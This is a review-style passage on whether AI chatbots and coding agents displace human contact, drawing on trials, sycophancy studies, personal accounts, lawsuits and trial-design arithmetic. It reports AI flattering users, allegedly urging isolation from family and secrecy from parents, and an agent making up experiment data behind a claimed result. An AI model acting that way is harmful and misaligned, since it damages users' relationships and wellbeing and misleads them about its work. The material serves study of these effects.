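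Kirk and colleagues conclude that personal conversations may have been a missed opportunity rather than a harm. But it is not obvious why discussing government policy with a chatbot would improve anyone's emotional health. Participants were not randomly assigned to one trial or the other, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

The French trial's control group instead carried on as usual, including with any AI they already used. This is the most realistic comparison, because it shows what happens when people add a daily personal conversation with AI to their ordinary lives. The people who did so became lonelier, although Osmonbekov reports that they enjoyed the conversations. This is compatible with the relief De Freitas and colleagues measured, because a pleasant 15-minute conversation can still replace something better.

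The harm may also have been small. When registering the trial, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (*Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, 2026) planned a sample large enough to detect an effect of just 0.06 SD. Most of the other trials would probably have missed an effect that small, so their failure to find one doesn't contradict the French result.

### Otherwise alone, or otherwise with a friend

A chatbot may make someone who would otherwise have spent the evening alone less lonely, and someone who would otherwise have called a friend lonelier. In a trial that includes both kinds of people, these effects can cancel out. Suppose 100 people talk to a chatbot one evening. Eighty would otherwise have been alone, and the chatbot makes each of them two points less lonely. The other 20 would have called a friend, and each ends up eight points lonelier than if they had. The total gain and the total loss are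 both 160 points, so the trial would report no average effect even though the chatbot affected everyone.

Some evidence supports the hopeful reading. In the 15-minute experiment, the chatbot clearly worked better than sitting alone. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher on the student trial, told UBC that companions might be valuable for more isolated people, such as elderly adults, because university students have so many chances to meet others. Osmonbekov mentions a New York programme in which nearly 1,000 older adults used an AI chatbot and reported less loneliness. Without a comparison group, though, it is hard to know how much of the improvement was due to the chatbot. In De Freitas and colleagues' week-long experiment, loneliness also fell among people who only answered questions about it.

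Some evidence also supports the gloomier reading. French participants in the AI group spent less time with friends and family. De Freitas also cites a survey of 1,060 US teenagers in which a third had chosen an AI companion over a person for an important or serious conversation. These teenagers had someone else they could have talked to, though we don't know whether that person would have helped.

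Which reading applies more often will depend on who uses the chatbot. Trials of the same chatbot could find a benefit among housebound widowers and a loss among students without contradicting each other. None of the trials discussed here sorted people by what they would otherwise have been doing, so they don't show how common each case is.

### When an agreeable AI makes people seem like hard work

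A chatbot could also affect people's relationships without taking time away from them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies of sycophantic AI, meaning AI that actively affirms its users' views and reasoning.

In one of the studies, 592 people described a personal problem and named a friend, relative or partner they would normally talk to about it. They then discussed the problem with either a flattering AI or a neutral one that presented several points of view. Afterwards, those who had used the flattering AI expected to need more effort to make that person understand them than those who had used the neutral one (by 0.18 SD). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (by 0.26 SD).

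The researchers then ran a three-week trial in which they assigned 1,364 US adults to a flattering AI, a neutral AI, an AI that challenged them, or no AI. People with an AI had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as whether to end a friendship. Those with the flattering AI were less satisfied with their dealings with other people than those with the neutral AI (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7, a difference of 0.20 SD). They did not spend detectably less time with others.

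Ibrahim and colleagues explain this as a change in the standard by which people judge each other. A friend has to hear the background, may misunderstand it or think you were in the wrong, and expects you to listen to their problems too. A flattering AI makes people feel understood without any of this. After three weeks with the neutral AI, participants felt more understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, by 0.56 points on average. With the flattering AI, the gap was 0.13 points, although their friends had not detectably become worse at understanding them.

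The narrower gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction. As with the other mediation analyses, randomisation doesn't prove that link, because people who were unhappy with their friends for other reasons may also have rated the AI more highly. Ibrahim and colleagues tested one alternative explanation, that the AI had turned people against whoever they were arguing with. In a separate study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with the flattering AI did not make them blame the other person more.

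This trial has an advantage over the ChatGPT deactivation experiment. Participants didn't know which kind of AI they had, so they would have found it harder to guess what answers the researchers expected. But the trial compared two kinds of AI, so it shows how flattery affects people who use AI for personal advice, not how using AI affects them. The researchers also made an effect more likely by choosing situations in which the user might be about to do something unwise.

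The same mechanism could operate at work. A programmer might take a half-formed plan to an agent, which reads the relevant code, works out what the programmer means and calls the approach sensible. A colleague would need ten minutes of explanation and might then say the plan won't work. After a few months of this, asking the colleague could feel like more trouble than it used to, even though the colleague is as helpful as ever. The programmer might also feel they had already discussed the plan enough, much as Chow and colleagues suggested about brainstorming with AI.

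This would be almost the opposite of what Tang and colleagues proposed for the AI systems of 2021. They thought that people became lonely because those systems never showed approval. Ibrahim and colleagues' results suggest that too much approval also harms people, although the harm comes later, when they deal with each other.

No one has yet tested the mechanism with work tasks, and there are reasons to expect a weaker effect. In another of the five studies, people rated the flattering AI higher than the neutral one for emotional support and for recognising their strengths, but not for practical information, which is what a programmer mostly wants. An agent may also have to report unflattering results, such as failed tests. But Ibrahim and colleagues think that an AI that remembers its users and reads their emails and documents could make people feel effortlessly understood without flattering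 them. Many workplace assistants already have this memory and access.

Letting users choose a less agreeable AI might not help much. When 500 people tried all three kinds of AI without labels, 54.6% preferred to continue with the flattering one, mostly because they felt it understood them best and found it easy to talk to.

### What carries over to work

Chatbots used for practical tasks relieve loneliness much less than companion chatbots do. De Freitas and colleagues randomly assigned 1,381 people to spend 15 minutes with a caring companion, a general assistant that gave no emotional responses, or a limited chatbot that could only help with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 points with the assistant, and didn't change significantly with the limited chatbot. People rated how heard they felt at 71 out of 100 with the companion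 and 25 with the assistant. A programmer who works with an agent all day is therefore unlikely to get much comfort from it to make up for any conversations they lose.

The findings on attachment don't apply well to work use either. In research that De Freitas reviews, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below every human relationship they were asked about. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people who talked about politics relied on the AI less and told it less about themselves than people who talked about personal matters. Work conversations are presumably more like the political ones. But the line between companion chatbots and general-purpose assistants isn't firm, because most participants who had used AI for company had used a general-purpose assistant, and Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model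 released in 2025 was already somewhat warm.

The loneliness in the French trial may not carry over either, if it came from brooding over personal matters. But practical use may still do harm. Zhao and colleagues found that people who had used AI mainly for practical purposes became slightly less lonely when they stopped. If AI affects these users by removing their reason to ask someone for help, most of the companion trials would have missed the effect, because their participants only added a short daily conversation to their usual routines and presumably still took the same questions to the same colleagues.

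The student trial is relevant here because people may become less lonely partly by giving support. If so, when someone asks an agent instead of a colleague, the colleague also loses a chance to feel less lonely by helping. That would fit the manager who told Mercurio that no one asked him anything any more. But this is a guess, since the students were texting for company and weren't working together.

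The comparison also matters when people use AI for work. A freelancer who asks an agent about an error at midnight loses no human contact, because they would otherwise have struggled on alone. A programmer in a busy office might otherwise have asked the person at the next desk. Two people can therefore use the same agent for the same number of hours and lose different amounts of human contact.

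## Reported cases of withdrawal from other people

Because averages can hide the few people who severely withdraw from others, most of the evidence about them comes from personal accounts, court filings and medical records. These reports often mix four different problems.

*Overwork* means long hours and lost sleep, whatever the reason. *Compulsive use* means continuing an activity despite wanting to stop, or long after it has stopped being useful. *Withdrawal* means avoiding or dropping friends, family or colleagues in a way that harms the person withdrawing. A *delusional belief* is a false belief that someone holds firmly, whatever the evidence against it.

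A story about overwork or lost sleep is a case of withdrawal only if it shows that the person saw less of others. Long nights leave less time for people, so overwork can lead to withdrawal. But a programmer who works until three every night for a month to launch a product may still have lunch with the same friends every day, and another who can't leave the AI agents alone may be sitting at the kitchen table with family around.

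### Sleepless nights with agents

In *Agent Psychosis*, Armin Ronacher (2026) writes that after a friend got him hooked on Claude, he lost sleep, spent two months prompting it excessively, and built a lot of tools he hardly used. This is overwork, and also compulsive use, since he kept making things he didn't need. He doesn't report losing touch with anyone.

He does think it matters whom people spend time with. He writes that enthusiasts who meet only other enthusiasts become more and more convinced that what they are doing makes sense, until an outsider looks at the code. An enthusiast in such a group might see as many people as before, so a researcher who only counted contacts would miss the problem.

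The friend was Peter Steinberger, whose *Just One More Prompt* began as a talk at a London meeting called Claude Code Anonymous. He told the audience that he gave nearly all his waking time to AI, and that he was "failing quite hard" to control what he called a slot machine addiction. He had built an app that let him reach his agents from his phone. By his own description this is compulsive use, but he shared the habit with other people. His audience had it too, and when he texted friends at four in the morning, they were also awake. Agents can't fully explain his hours, because he had worked the same way when he started his previous company.

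Steve Yegge, another well-known programmer, mostly describes exhaustion. In *The AI Vampire*, he writes that he falls asleep suddenly at all hours of the day after long coding sessions. Willison (2026), who quotes the essay, reports that Yegge now needs more sleep and considers four hours of agent work a day a more realistic pace. A programmer who kept to that pace would have plenty of time left for other people.

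Nearly a dozen professional and amateur developers described a similar pull in interviews for LeadDev's *The “just one more prompt” era is here* (2026). An agent sometimes solves a problem at once and sometimes fails badly, so there is always a chance that the next prompt will work. Yegge told LeadDev that these random rewards are as addictive as a casino. In *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding*, Thomas (2026) compares the experience to "dark flow", a term from gambling research for an absorbed state that resembles the satisfaction of skilled work but lacks its benefits.

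Bhavin Sheth, who runs a software company, told LeadDev that he used to stop when he got stuck and now keeps going. Many programmers would have gone to find a colleague when they got stuck, so this change could both lengthen the working day and reduce how much they talk to each other.

Axios' *AI agents are scrambling power users' brains* (2026) adds several prominent cases. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, spends 16 hours a day giving commands to agents. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, reported staying up for 19 hours. Quentin Rousseau, a co-founder of the software company Rootly, couldn't sleep for months after he switched to agents, and eventually needed prescription medication. These reports describe working hours and sleep, but not contact with friends or family. Axios also points out that programmers worked through the night long before they had agents.

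Almost none of these accounts include measurements. One exception is *The AI Vampire Is Real, and I Have the Bite Marks*, by a chief AI officer who writes as promptedbyeric. Fitness trackers don't record time spent with friends, but this writer's tracker showed a sleep score that rose from 74% to 78% over four months, then fell to 70% in eight weeks.

### What friends and relatives noticed

The clearest case of withdrawal among agent users is Naz Avo, who founded a company that makes software for employers. After new Anthropic tools came out in early 2026, he skipped sleep because he hadn't used up his daily limits and felt guilty about closing his laptop. His late nights cut into his social life, and his friends began to complain that he was never available. In March, after a couple of months, he made a rule to close his laptop at six. He told LeadDev that his decisions improved the next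 day and his work didn't suffer.

His friends' complaints are better evidence of withdrawal than a general feeling of having been absorbed, although Avo himself reported them. The case was also mild, since he still had these friends and needed no treatment or outside help to change his habits.

In *Second thoughts on being raptured by Claude Code*, Samuel describes something similar at an earlier stage. She was running between four and ten sessions at once, going to bed hours late, and growing reluctant to do anything else. She avoided requests for help from people who used only ordinary chatbots. Her mother said she was worried.

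Then, by chance, she had a day of video meetings followed by a dog walk with one friend, dinner with another and a comedy show. Afterwards she felt different, left the laptop closed and slept for ten hours. She now plans a day with other people every week, similar to the lunches that Fung's team arranged, but organised for herself.

Samuel writes that people in this state disconnect from their families and their work, but her own experience was less extreme. She had lost interest in some kinds of contact but still had friends to meet and a day full of meetings. She also overestimated how much she used AI. Her use felt constant, but tracking software recorded an average of two to three hours a day, out of more than 14 hours on her devices. Other people who say that AI took over their lives may also be overestimating their hours.

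Some people give up other things before they give up time with people. Stannard writes in *Escaping the LLM Coding Rat Race* that he felt he was falling behind whenever his agents were idle. From the start of 2026 he gave up video games and most other leisure, but kept the time he spent with his children. He may have lost some contact with friends if those friendships depended on the games, but he doesn't mention it.

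### A question from a friend

Jiralerspong (2026), an AI researcher, describes a different danger in *Chasing the Karpathy Peak (and Falling Off Slop Cliff)*. He felt more and more productive as he handed over more of his experiments, while his real output fell. He illustrates this with a stylised story in which a researcher proudly shows a friend a result that beats the baseline by 15%, but doesn't know which dataset it used when the friend asks. The AI agent couldn't get the real data and had made up 1,000 examples, only five of which were distinct. Jiralerspong writes that something very similar happened to him.

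This was a mistaken belief but hardly a delusion, because one question was enough to end it. He doesn't describe withdrawing from anyone, but his story is relevant because another person corrected him. Ronacher also writes of a "reality check" when the work occasionally involves other people. Withdrawal could therefore make the other problems worse, since someone who stops showing their work to friends and colleagues has fewer chances to find out that it has gone wrong.

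### A fuller diary and a quieter day

Agents can also have the opposite effect. In *My AI agent is making me lamer*, Desai (2026) describes using personal agents to handle her email, appointments and refunds. The agents have also found things for her to do with her husband and friends that she thinks are better than what she would have suggested. She says she is doing more in real life than before.

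Yet she also says that she sits by herself all day typing into different chats. She had expected to spend the time she saved on things she loved, but found herself asking an agent at ten at night what discount she could get. Many of her meetings with new people used to begin with aimless browsing, when she would message someone who seemed interesting in an online group and then meet them for coffee.

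Desai's agents may therefore have increased her contact with people she already knew while reducing her chances of meeting anyone new. Her social life would look better if measured by evenings out but might look worse if measured by new acquaintances, and she doesn't give figures for either. Her agents also do a different job from a programmer's, since few people use coding agents to find plays to see.

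### Three plaintiffs who began with practical tasks

Court filings describe much more serious cases. In November 2025, Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven suits against OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users. According to the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, four of the users had died. The three survivors, Jacob Irwin, Allan Brooks and Hannah Madden, had all first used ChatGPT for work or other practical tasks. Everything below about what ChatGPT did to them is an allegation.

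Irwin worked in cybersecurity in Wisconsin. According to Tech Justice Law's amended Irwin complaint (2025), he used ChatGPT like a smart colleague and proudly showed his mother how fast he could now code. He went through a difficult breakup in December 2024, but for the next three months he sent only 10 to 20 messages a day, all about work. In April he began developing ideas about quantum physics with ChatGPT. Tech Justice Law alleges that he came to treat it as an "AI brother" and to believe he had discovered a way to travel faster than light. Between May and August 2025 he spent 63 days in psychiatric hospitals, and he later lost his home.

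Brooks, from Ontario, had been using ChatGPT since 2023 for emails and work tasks. He too came to believe that he had made a mathematical discovery. Tech Justice Law's amended Brooks complaint (2025) states that a mental health crisis caused him to lose money and his reputation, and that he had no earlier mental illness. All Global News' *ChatGPT and Teen Tragedy* reports that both men withdrew from people close to them who tried to persuade them to use ChatGPT less, and that they sometimes used it for more than 14 hours a day.

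Madden, an account manager at a technology company, began using ChatGPT for work in 2024. In June 2025, outside working hours, she started asking it about spirituality. Creative Collaboration's *Lawsuits allege ChatGPT led to suicide, psychosis* (2025) reports her allegations that it impersonated divine beings and that she quit her job and fell deep into debt at its urging. TechRepublic's *Seven More Lawsuits Allege ChatGPT Drove Suicides, Psychosis* adds that she alleges it encouraged her to isolate herself from her family.

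A later suit, Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), alleges that ChatGPT diagnosed Scott Winters with a nervous-system disorder and gave him a recovery plan. He allegedly came to believe that he didn't need a doctor and that seeing one could kill him. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT isolated him from relatives who urged him to get medical care.

These people seem to have withdrawn for a different reason from Avo, who had no free evenings left. Irwin and Brooks avoided people who objected to what they were doing, and Winters allegedly lost touch with relatives who disagreed with his plan. People can withdraw in this way even when they have free time, so closing the laptop at six, which was enough for Avo, might do little for a person who thinks their family is wrong about a great discovery.

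Most people use ChatGPT for practical tasks, so most people who later get into trouble with it will have started that way. The fact that the three survivors did too doesn't show that using AI for work leads to such crises. Lawyers also have a reason to choose plaintiffs who were healthy and used ChatGPT sensibly at first, because that makes the product look more like the cause. Still, these cases suggest that starting with work doesn't protect everyone. In each case, the trouble allegedly began after the conversations had moved on to other subjects, such as physics or religion.

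### What OpenAI and the courts have said

OpenAI told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism for *Misaligned* (2026) that these were "incredibly heartbreaking situations". The company said it had continued to train ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm conversations down and guide people towards real-world support.

In January 2026 the Superior Court of California (2026) heard a request to coordinate eight of the private cases, which are now proceeding together. The decision to coordinate them concerns how to manage the cases, not whether the allegations are true. Other cases may end without a finding. Character.AI told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that it had reached a settlement with families who sued it, and a settlement does not require either side to prove its claims.

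Eight US states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforces delusions and gives dangerous medical advice. Florida had sued in June. According to Shanley in *Florida sues Open AI, Sam Altman*, its complaint portrays a product designed to create emotional dependence.

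Arizona's suit contains the most direct allegation about withdrawal. According to Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, the state claims that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities. A teenager who follows such advice might see their parents as often as before but confide in them less, and so lose some of their support.

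OpenAI replied that it has built protections for young people that many other AI products lack, including parental controls and break reminders. It also said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on it.

The average is reassuring about the typical teenager, but a few could still be using ChatGPT very heavily. If one teenager in a hundred spent five hours a day on it and the rest spent 12 minutes, the average would still be just under 15 minutes. Teenagers who use ChatGPT for learning could also be using it for company.

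The states are suing under consumer protection laws, so the cases depend largely on how OpenAI designed ChatGPT and what it told the public. A ruling for either side may therefore not establish how many teenagers withdrew from their friends.

### Sorting the cases

The table sorts the main cases by the four problems. A dash means the accounts above don't report that problem. The last four rows are allegations.

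| Person | Overwork or very long hours | Compulsive use | Withdrawal | Delusional belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ronacher | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Steinberger | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Yegge | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Rousseau | Lost sleep | Yes | – | – |
| Avo | Yes | Yes | Yes, for a couple of months | – |
| Samuel | Yes | Yes | Slight | – |
| Stannard | Yes | Yes | Gave up leisure, kept time with his children | – |
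| Jiralerspong | – | Yes | – | Mistaken, but easily corrected |
| Desai | – | Slight | Mixed | – |
| Irwin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brooks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Madden | – | Dependence | Yes | Yes |
| Winters | – | Dependence | Yes | False belief about doctors |

Among the agent users, overwork and compulsion are common and clear withdrawal is rare. In the court cases, withdrawal always occurs alongside a serious false belief. Some of this difference must come from how people ended up in each group. Lawyers take on severe cases, and someone who was merely unavailable for two months has no grounds to sue. The agent users wrote publicly about their experience or agreed to talk to a reporter, which someone who has stopped answering messages is unlikely to do.

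Most of the agent users' accounts are also self-reports. A partner who has eaten dinner alone for two months might describe the same period differently, and might have noticed the change sooner.

### The dispute over "AI psychosis"

People use the term "AI psychosis" for nearly everything in the table. Karpathy said he had been in a "state of AI psychosis" while working out what agents could do, and Tan called his own experience "cyber psychosis". Stannard uses the term for his need to keep his agents busy. None of them meant psychosis in the psychiatric sense of losing touch with reality.

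In medicine, psychosis covers delusions, hallucinations and seriously disordered thinking. James MacCabe, a psychiatrist at King's College London, argues that "AI delusional disorder" would be a better name, because the reported cases consist mostly of delusions. Irwin's lawyers use a similar phrase, "AI-related delusional disorder". But Good Morning America reports that his medical records, as quoted in the lawsuit, also mention hallucinations and paranoid thinking. The narrower name may therefore not fit every case.

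Clinicians also disagree about what the name implies about cause. A 2025 case report by the psychiatrist Joseph Pierre and colleagues used the more cautious term "AI-associated psychosis". Their patient was a 26-year-old woman who came to believe she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. She had no history of psychosis, and in her chat logs the chatbot encouraged the belief. But she had been short of sleep and was taking prescribed stimulants, either of which could have contributed.

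That case suggests that the problems could be connected through sleep loss. Programmers who work through the night with agents lose sleep, and severe sleep loss can bring on psychotic symptoms in some people. If one of these programmers became ill, the chatbot's flattery might have had little to do with it. However, none of the agent users above reported such symptoms.

Loose use of the term "AI psychosis" may make a tired programmer sound mentally ill. A family that sees it applied to cheerful software founders may also fail to recognise an emergency at home. Dr Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist interviewed for *ChatGPT told them they were special* (Bellan and Silberling, 2025), uses a different phrase, "codependency by design". It fits the allegations about withdrawal better than "psychosis" does, but it assumes that the design is to blame.

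### How often it happens

The programmer Tom Dale wrote in February 2026 that nearly every software engineer he had talked to was having some degree of mental health crisis (republished in Willison, 2026). He mentioned compulsive use of agents and near-manic episodes. But he didn't say how many engineers he had talked to, and those in distress may have been more likely to talk to him.

LeadDev's article at least gives a total, with one of nearly a dozen developers describing complaints from friends. We can't use that share to estimate how common withdrawal from friends is among developers, because the reporter was writing about people who couldn't stop prompting. Developers who stop work at the end of the day would have had little to contribute.

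The nearest thing to a proper estimate comes from OpenAI. In October 2025, it estimated that 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so this would be about 1.2 million people. OpenAI separately estimated that 0.07%, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

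These figures describe what people typed, and OpenAI could not see whether they had stopped meeting their friends. The figures would miss anyone who withdrew without mentioning it to ChatGPT, and might include people who exaggerated in a bad week. A programmer who neglected friends for a coding agent would probably show no sign of emotional attachment. The share among heavy users could also be much higher, because the denominator includes people who asked only one question that week.

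The weekly shares can't be turned into yearly ones either. The yearly share would be 0.15% if the same people showed signs every week, but it could be many times larger if different people did each week.

### Whether AI began it

Even a large number of cases would not show that AI had caused them. Roughly 25 people per 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder for the first time each year. At that rate, about 200,000 of 800 million ChatGPT users would develop one each year even if ChatGPT had no effect. Many of them would probably talk to it while they were becoming ill, and some would withdraw from their families, as people with psychosis often did before chatbots existed.

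The order of events in a single case is more informative than the number of cases, but it seldom shows what caused what. Irwin's breakup came four months before his conversations with ChatGPT about physics. His lawyers stress that his use stayed normal in between, which counts against the idea that he turned to ChatGPT for comfort right away. But the breakup could have left him with fewer people to talk to by April, or an illness could have started before anyone noticed it.

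Chat logs record what the chatbot wrote at the time. Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who later died by suicide, had avoided contacting his mother on her birthday. ChatGPT told him that "you don't owe anyone your presence", according to logs in his family's lawsuit quoted by Bellan and Silberling. They also report that he had never told ChatGPT anything that suggested he got on badly with his family.

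The chatbot's reply is direct evidence that it encouraged him to keep his distance. It is weaker evidence that the chatbot started the avoidance, because he was already avoiding the call when it replied. Earlier conversations might show how the avoidance began, but they would leave out anything he didn't mention, such as an argument at home or a call he decided not to make.

Relatives can supply some of the information missing from chat logs. Meetali Jain, one of Irwin's lawyers, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that Irwin is alive only because his mother persisted in getting him care. She had seen his coding projects when he still used ChatGPT as a work tool, so she could compare him with how he had been before. But relatives usually learn about the chatbot after they have begun to worry, and may then blame it for earlier changes that had another cause.

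## What it would take to separate cause from selection

The result of each study so far has at least one other possible explanation. In the table, "feeling" covers connection and mood as well as loneliness.

| Study | What made AI use differ | Compared with | How long | Measured | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys of workers, such as ADP's | Workers and employers chose | People who used AI less | One survey at a time | Mostly feeling | Different jobs and personalities |
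| Tang and colleagues' workplace experiments | Chance | No AI | Three days | Both | A disrupted routine, or guessing the purpose |
| Chow and colleagues | The imagined situation | The same people imagining no AI | One sitting | Intended contact | People may not do what they say |
| Dillon and colleagues | Chance | Workers without the assistant | About six months | Contact | Too few teammates had it for meetings to change |
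| Hoffmann and colleagues | A project's rank, just above a cut-off | Projects just below it | Over a year | Share of work spent managing projects | More coding, rather than fewer exchanges |
| *The Cybernetic Teammate* | Chance | People without AI, alone or in pairs | One day | Feeling | Novelty |
| Zhao and colleagues | Chance | A one-day break | Two weeks, then a follow-up | Both | Expectations and unequal dropout |
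| Fang and colleagues, on heavy use | Participants chose | Lighter users | Four weeks | Both | Lonely people using it more |
| Fréget and colleagues | Chance | Life as usual | 28 days | Both | Brooding over personal matters |
| Folk and Dunn | Participants chose | People equally isolated at the start | A year | Feeling | Events that changed both |
| Zhang and colleagues | Participants chose | Lighter users | About a year | Both, but contact only at the end | Having few people to see led to chatbot use |

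Three of these studies (Tang et al., Zhao et al. and Fréget et al.) randomly assigned people to more or less AI and measured both human contact and loneliness. None lasted longer than 28 days. The longer studies either let people choose how much AI to use or recorded only what they did in work software.

Running the same trials for a year would help, but they assigned AI to individuals, and one person's use of AI can also change how much contact colleagues in the comparison group have.

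### When one person stops asking

Suppose Priya and Ben each have 20 conversations a week with colleagues, including four in which Priya asks Ben a question. A trial gives Priya an agent and puts Ben in the control group. Priya now asks the agent instead, so she and Ben both drop to 16 conversations. The researchers find no difference between the two and wrongly conclude that agents don't affect contact.

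The same thing can happen with any outcome that depends on other people. If Ben also misses being asked, the trial would count his disappointment as part of normal life without AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* (2025) makes a related theoretical argument that replacing one worker with AI can affect the workers who remain, for example by making it harder for them to monitor each other's work.

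Researchers should randomise whole teams, because one person's use of an AI agent can also reduce their colleagues' human contact. When everyone on a randomly chosen team gets an agent, comparing that team with teams without agents counts the conversations that teammates lost with each other. It also captures changes that need several people, such as a team getting into the habit of replying "have you asked Claude?" Some effects will still spread between teams, so researchers should choose teams that seldom work together.

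One published experiment comes close to this, and its result counts against the idea that AI displaces human contact. *The Impact of Generative AI Adoption on Organizational Networks*, a working paper by Büchsenschuss, Koch-Bayram and colleagues, describes a trial with 316 employees in 42 teams at a European technology services firm. Some got an AI assistant that could draw on the company's own information, and the rest worked as usual. After three months, those with the assistant collaborated and shared knowledge with more colleagues.

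According to HCL Review's *Organizational Network Transformation Through Grounded GenAI*, people with the assistant gained about 7.8 collaboration connections on average, compared with 1.1 in the control group, and 5.2 knowledge-sharing connections, compared with 0.8. The researchers think the assistant freed up time for collaboration and made its users more useful people to ask.

However, employees with the assistant also took on more projects, and some of the new connections may have come with the extra work. A count of connections also doesn't show how much time people spent together. It is unclear whether the trial solved the problem of Priya and Ben. The first version of the summary describes assigning teams, but the revised version, *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks*, describes assigning "members of 42 teams". If members of the same team were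 in different groups, some of the difference could come from colleagues turning to the person with the assistant instead of to each other.

De Stefano and Oseguera (2026) registered another trial, *Generative AI and the Restructuring of Workplace Collaboration*, in which 330 freelancers would work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. The trial randomizes each pair as a unit. Logs record how often people consult their partner and a supervisor, at what stage, and about what. The supervisor has information specific to the firm, so the trial can test whether people still ask for things that only a person knows, which Chow and colleagues mostly couldn't. The work was due to finish at the end of November 2026, and no results are out yet. Because the project is short, the trial can't show what happens to colleagues who have known each other for years.

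### How many people a trial needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual threshold for statistical significance, a study comparing two equal groups needs about 16 ÷ effect² people in each group, with the effect measured in standard deviations (SD). This is because the effect must be about 2.8 times its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary by chance. With n people in each group, the standard error is √(2/n) SD, so n must be about 2 × 2.8² ÷ effect², or roughly 16 ÷ effect².

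A trial therefore needs about 180 people per group to detect an effect of 0.3 SD, and 1,600 per group, about nine times as many, to detect an effect of 0.1 SD.

Randomising whole teams raises the required sample size further. Teammates share a manager, a workload and often a room, so eight people from one team provide less information than eight unconnected people. With teams of eight and a correlation of 0.05 between teammates' outcomes, researchers have to multiply the sample by 1 + (8 − 1) × 0.05, or 1.35.

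That correlation is an assumption. It may be reasonable for loneliness, but teammates' amounts of contact are probably more alike, because every conversation between two of them counts for both. The last column uses 0.2 instead.

| Effect to detect | People per group, randomised individually | In teams of eight, correlation 0.05 | In teams of eight, correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 SD | 180 | 240 (30 teams) | 430 (54 teams) |
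| 0.1 SD | 1,600 | 2,160 (270 teams) | 3,840 (480 teams) |

A trial would need about 3,200 people to reliably check the 0.10 SD fall in loneliness that Zhao and colleagues found, or 4,320 if it randomised teams instead of individuals.

Measuring people beforehand can reduce the number of participants a trial needs. If scores before and after the trial correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the earlier score removes about half of the variation in the later one (0.7² is 0.49), so the trial needs about half as many people.

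Low take-up has the opposite effect. In the Microsoft trial, getting Copilot turned only about 36% of workers into regular users. If regular use changed an outcome by 0.3 SD and occasional use had no effect, the average difference between the groups would be 0.11 SD. Detecting it would take nearly 1,400 people per group, instead of the 180 needed to detect a 0.3 SD difference.

### Programmers who won't work without AI

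People who direct agents all day are the hardest to study this way, because many of them refuse to join a group without AI. METR (2026) found this when it tried to repeat its experiment on programmers' speed. From August 2025, it paid 57 experienced open-source developers $50 an hour to work on their own projects, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. The lower pay, down from $150 an hour, probably contributed. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR concluded that its data did not reliably measure how much AI speeds people up.

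A trial of human contact would have the same problem. If programmers kept their hardest tasks out of it, the trial would miss the work on which they are most likely to ask a colleague for help.

METR's developers also had trouble reporting how long a task took, because they often worked on something else while an agent ran. This is a problem for any study that relates hours of AI use to human contact. If an agent runs for two hours while the programmer has lunch with the team, a log could record that time as AI use.

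### When everything changes at once

Companies rarely introduce AI agents without changing other things at the same time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a software company with several hundred engineers over the two years around its "2×" mandate. The company gave engineers unlimited use of AI coding tools and made skill with AI a priority. If its engineers had started talking to each other less, the cause might have been the tools or the pressure to produce more.

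Layoffs and smaller teams cause a similar problem. If a team shrinks from eight people to five, each remaining member has four teammates instead of seven. Contact within the team could fall by over 40% even if everyone were still just as willing to ask for help. Comparing the team before and after it adopted agents would make the whole fall look like an effect of the agents.

If the company cut the team because agents could do the work, AI did cause the loss of contact, by removing colleagues. An estimate adjusted for team size would leave out this part of the effect, while an unadjusted one would combine it with changes in how often people ask each other questions. Researchers should report both estimates, because encouraging people to talk to colleagues does little good if those colleagues have left.

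The amount people work from home can also change when a company introduces AI agents. Randomising teams within one company controls for changes that affect all teams equally, such as a new rule on office attendance, but not for managers letting only the teams with agents work from home.

### A ban, and hundreds of outages

Sometimes people lose access to AI for reasons that have nothing to do with their social lives. On 31 March 2023, Italian authorities banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI blocked it in Italy for four weeks. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) used the ban to compare software developers on GitHub in Italy with similar developers in France and Portugal, who could still use ChatGPT.

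The method, called *difference-in-differences*, subtracts the change in France and Portugal from the change in Italy. It assumes that, without the ban, activity would have changed in the same way in all three countries. The groups had followed similar paths in the eight weeks before the ban, which makes the assumption more believable but doesn't prove it.

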